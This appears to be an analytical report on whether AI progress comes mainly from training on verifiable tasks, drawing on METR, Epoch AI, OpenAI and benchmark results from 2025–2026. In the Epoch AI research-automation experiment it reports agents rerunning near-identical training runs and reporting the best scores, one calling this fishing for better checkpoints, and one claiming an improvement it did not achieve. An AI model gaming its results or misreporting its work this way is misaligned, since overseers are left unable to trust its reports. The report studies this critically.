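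Lines fitted to a year or two of data have predicted the next six to twelve months well when developers kept extending the same methods and the tests were still hard enough for the best models. Over longer periods, the forecast depends on how often the rate of progress changes and by how much, and there have been too few changes to estimate either. For example, ten years at 14 points a year would take the ECI from 174 to 314, but it would reach 384 if the rate doubled halfway through and 279 if the rate halved.

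## Whether AI improves mainly at what it is trained for

AI scores began to rise faster in 2024, when developers changed how they trained models. According to the technical thesis, a model becomes good mainly at what its developers train it to do, so the new training should have helped most with the kinds of task it used. If that is right, a rising score is good evidence of where developers put their effort, but much weaker evidence of what AI can do on other kinds of task.

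The thesis that AI improves mainly at what it is trained for is hard to test because "what it is trained for" can be read broadly or narrowly. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text on every subject, so one could say that developers trained it for law, cooking and grief counselling. On the narrowest reading, nobody trained a model to prove a theorem that had no known proof, so any such proof by a model refutes the thesis. Testing the thesis requires predicting which tasks will improve fastest. For reinforcement learning, the obvious candidates are tasks whose answers can be checked.

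### Why verifiable tasks suit reinforcement learning

In one common method, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its R1 model, the model attempts the same problem several times. A program marks each attempt, and the training procedure compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

- $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
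- $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for the group.
- $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of how much they vary.
- $A_i$ is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time. Developers therefore need many attempts at problems the model can already solve occasionally.

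The time it takes to mark attempts therefore matters. A hundred rounds of training on a thousand problems, with eight attempts at each problem per round, require marking 800,000 attempts. If a program takes a second to mark each one, a hundred computers can finish in a little over two hours. An expert who takes ten minutes for each would need about 67 years of full-time work.

The marks also have to be accurate. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. If the model is right only 1% of the time, out of 10,000 attempts the judge accepts 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones. More than four-fifths of the rewards go to mistakes, and training teaches the model to make the kinds of mistakes that fool the judge. This is less of a problem with a proof checker, which is much harder to fool.

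Slow feedback is another problem. A program's tests run in seconds, but a company may need months to find out whether it chose a good research direction, and by then many other things will have affected the result.

Even for programming, a computer can check only part of what people want. METR (2025) gave AI agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects couldn't easily use as it was, because it lacked adequate tests, broke the project's formatting rules or had other quality problems. We would expect this if the technical thesis is right, because rewarding a model for passing tests does little to train it to write code that other programmers can read.

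Developers can partly avoid this problem by having another AI model do the marking, which is cheap and works for essays as well as sums. But that model has to judge well. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. If models can't yet judge arguments as well as people can, rewards from an AI judge will be least reliable where no program can check the answer.

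### The same growth at different levels

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found a less clear split between abilities that improve quickly and those that hardly improve than we might expect if training followed only what was easy to check. METR took nine existing benchmarks with public scores for many models, found or estimated how long each task takes a person, and calculated time horizons much as it had for software.

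| Area | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Computer use was far behind, but its time horizon was growing about as fast as in the other areas. If that horizon was 50 times shorter than software's and doubled every four months, it would need 5.6 doublings, or a little under two years, to reach software's level at the time. METR also put the lag at about two years. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the areas.

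Self-driving is the most important exception for the technical thesis. Its measure grew only about 1.5-fold a year, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year. Tesla had worked on driving for years, so the slow growth can't be due to lack of interest. An objective that matters a great deal to a company may still be a poor training objective if mistakes are dangerous and real-world feedback is slow.

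The similar growth rates elsewhere may have come from a general ability that raised performance in every area (Epoch AI's "deep" world), or from developers working on every area at once (its "contingent" world). METR's choice of benchmarks also limits the comparison. Benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and mark, which makes it easier to improve performance on them with reinforcement learning, and people may publish benchmarks mostly in areas where they expect progress soon. METR pointed out that management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that these benchmarks barely test.

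The time horizon isn't a sensible measure for every skill either. In tests of video understanding, video length hardly affected how well models did. One model answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of half an hour to an hour. Extrapolating from those scores would give a "horizon" of more than a thousand minutes, which would show only that long videos don't require many more steps of thought than short ones.

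### AI research as a test of judgement

AI research is a good test of the limits of training on verifiable tasks, because it mixes programming with decisions that nobody can check quickly. AI companies also have a strong incentive to automate it. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), a post on GreaterWrong, argued that coding agents were almost the only competent agents of 2025 because the industry was small and had made engineering its priority. That may be true, but programming was also the easiest thing to train, so it is difficult to tell how much of the agents' competence came from the industry's priorities and how much from the ease of training.

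OpenAI's figures for its own staff show uneven results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Ease of verification alone doesn't explain these two figures. One can test whether code for running models works and measure how fast it is, so it looks like an excellent training target, yet the agents did badly at it. Perhaps these tasks were harder or depended more on the peculiarities of OpenAI's computers. We can infer something about training from a difference in success rates only if we have another way to compare how hard the tasks are, and the estimated time a person would need is a rough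 measure.

Agents have improved at longer tasks too. In March they completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. But OpenAI warned, according to EconoTimes, that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If researchers learned which tasks agents can handle and assigned more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

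Agents were less independent when the job required decisions. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was only a tiny part of agents' output. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes later interviews in which OpenAI's researchers criticised agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important insights into pretraining for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas for long.

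Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI can come up with ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had to invent a new way to improve a model after pretraining. The researchers compared the agents' work with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They chose models that had not seen the SDPO paper, cut them off from the internet and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time.

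OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from SDPO, or 35% on a more generous assessment, but its method slowed training a lot and it seems to have copied earlier techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 claimed an improvement but produced none. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better scores, which can make a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. Both models acknowledged this in their notes, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

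The task had a numerical score, so in one sense it was verifiable. But each attempt took hours of expensive computing, so developers could hardly have trained a model on hundreds of thousands of them. The agents' behaviour also looks like that of a system trained to get high scores, because they found a way to raise the score without finding a better method.

Newer models did better, but their training data probably included descriptions of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and it searched the code it was given for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks. The experiment compared the models' work with a single human invention, which its inventors had found worth publishing, so an ordinary researcher given the same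 3,000 hours might not have matched it either.

Other attempts at whole research projects have also gone badly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions before them rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most evidence for self-improving AI comes from narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. At METR, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), neither of the top two models on the ECI met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's own work.

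In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work. He compares the length of task that agents can do with 80% reliability inside AI companies to the length predicted from their benchmark scores. The prediction was 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google.

Part of this gap may have nothing to do with training. METR's own contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who already knew the software. If OpenAI's estimates of human time are for staff who know its systems, while METR's benchmark times come from newcomers, familiarity could account for most of a 33-fold difference and leave a factor of roughly two to seven. The effect of familiarity would be constant, so progress on benchmarks would still carry over to real work at the same rate. Naam also finds that the gap has been growing,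 because OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. This growth is better evidence for the technical thesis than the size of the gap, though it covers only four months.

### Mathematics, physics and forecasting

The successes of 2026 extend beyond programming. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

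Mathematics was a training target, but developers could not have trained the models on solutions to these problems, because none existed. The models must have applied what they learned from solved problems to unsolved ones, often in very different branches of mathematics.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results that people had produced in the previous decade, according to djbinder. These figures don't suggest that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can be hard to discover but easy to check. Being able to check results still matters. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October 2026, many with formal proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. Mathematicians can find and correct mistakes like this, while someone who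 gets bad strategic advice from an AI may never find out that it was bad.

*TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI agents on 50 research problems in theoretical physics and let them use the tools a physicist would have. The problems were unpublished, so the agents could not have memorized the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 final answers right, for less than $3 each on average. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors.

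But these were well-defined calculations marked only on the final answer, a kind of problem that also suits reinforcement learning. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, includes tasks in which a model has to work out what happens to a published theory when conditions change. With computational tools, models made far fewer calculation errors but about as many conceptual ones. The remaining failures included missing arguments, which a correct final number doesn't rule out. Models do more than calculate, since choosing the right calculation takes a good deal of physics, but they seem to be better at reaching an answer than at building the theory behind it.

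Forecasting real events seems to depend on judgement, so AI progress at it is harder for the technical thesis to explain. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with about 20 points in spring 2025. In September 2026, AI systems also took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines.

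A tie between AI and professional forecasters is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. It may even be the expected result if the professionals were already close to the limit of what anyone can know. But it contradicts the idea that AI improves only at programming and mathematics.

Forecasts, however, can be checked, as proofs can, once the outcome is known. Developers needn't wait for new outcomes, because they can train a model on past questions, provided that it hasn't already read the answers. The people who enter bots in these contests design them for forecasting, so some of the improvement may come from their work and some from better general models.

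| Task | How one can check the result | Was it a training target? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving open conjectures | Proof checker or expert readers | Proofs in general were, but not these theorems |
| Physics calculations | Compare the final answer | Similar calculations probably were |
| Forecasting events | Wait, or use past questions | For the builders of bots, yes |
| Inventing a training method | Expensive training runs | Companies want it, but can't run many attempts |
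| Designing a useful AI evaluation | Ask experts | Probably much less than the others |

The table fits the prediction about verifiable tasks fairly well. AI did best on tasks with a clear check that is easy to repeat, whether or not the subject seems to require judgement. But the fit may partly reflect hindsight, because it is easy to notice that a task was checkable after AI has succeeded at it.

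### Two readings of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored less than 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

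The case for general ability is that the games are meant to be unfamiliar, so a player can't succeed just by recalling facts, and that two companies' models improved greatly within eight months. Steady progress in general ability could produce a jump of roughly this size, because scores rise steeply in the middle of an S-shaped curve. The trend since 2024 puts the best ECI at about 158 in March, and Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, so a rise of about 16 points accompanied a rise from under 1% to 79% on ARC-AGI-3. On OTIS Mock AIME, the competition mathematics test, scores rose from 1% to 87% between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are 24 ECI points apart.

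The comparison supports that reading less than it seems to, though, because competition mathematics was itself a training target. The case for targeted effort is that wins in a game can be checked automatically, so developers can invent thousands of similar games and use them for reinforcement learning. They also had a reason to target ARC-AGI-3, because it was famous and its low scores were embarrassing. OpenAI paid enough attention to it to publish an explanation of how two settings had raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other let it condense what had happened so far.

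Such settings can be legitimate, since a person playing the games can remember the last few moves and a model that loses its notes is at an unfair disadvantage. But the gap of nearly 30 points between Astra's two results is much larger than the gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. The adapted result shows what a model can achieve with suitable help, while the standard one is better for comparing models.

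If the models have learned to explore unfamiliar situations, they should also do well on their first attempt at games that weren't designed to resemble ARC-AGI-3, but if developers trained them on close imitations of it, their scores should fall sharply when the format changes. The ARC-AGI-3 result alone can't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly right, since practice on thousands of varied games might be a good way to teach exploration.

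### How far training carries over

The most direct test is to train a model in one area and test it in others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) first compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most of those that had improved at mathematics showed little of that gain in other areas. The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using different methods. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while those trained to imitate written solutions often got worse in them. The training method can evidently matter as much as the subject.

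*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the type of exercise matters too. Its models set themselves small programming puzzles, such as working out what input would make a program give a certain output, and a computer checked the answers. Two seven-billion-parameter models gained 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests, although they had practised only on code. Models that other researchers had trained on ordinary programming problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics.

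Whether training in one area helps in another also depends on the subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used 92,000 verifiable problems from six areas. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved readily with training in other areas. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved much only when the model trained on them directly. The researchers' explanation is that pretraining data contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so a little training in any kind of reasoning helps models use what they learned in pretraining.

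*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports that explanation. When the researchers rewarded one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at random, its score on a mathematics test still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards can't have taught it any mathematics, so they must have brought out habits it already had. Other families of models mostly didn't benefit. The result is a reason for caution about carry-over in general, because an improvement in mathematics after training on code may also come from knowledge the model already had.

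These experiments rule out the strictest form of the technical thesis, because they show that practice on code can improve a model's mathematics. They also count against the idea that training on anything improves everything. But the models were far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and most of the tests had answers a computer could check. The experiments leave open whether a model that practises proofs gets better at choosing a research direction, managing a ward or noticing that a client has asked the wrong question.

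That gap matters for forecasts of when AI will automate whole occupations. METR observed in 2025 that the date depends on the last skills AI acquires. If training carries over well, those skills will improve along with the rest, and trends in mathematics or programming are a reasonable guide to them. If it carries over badly, they won't improve until somebody finds a way to score them and decides that it is worth the expense.
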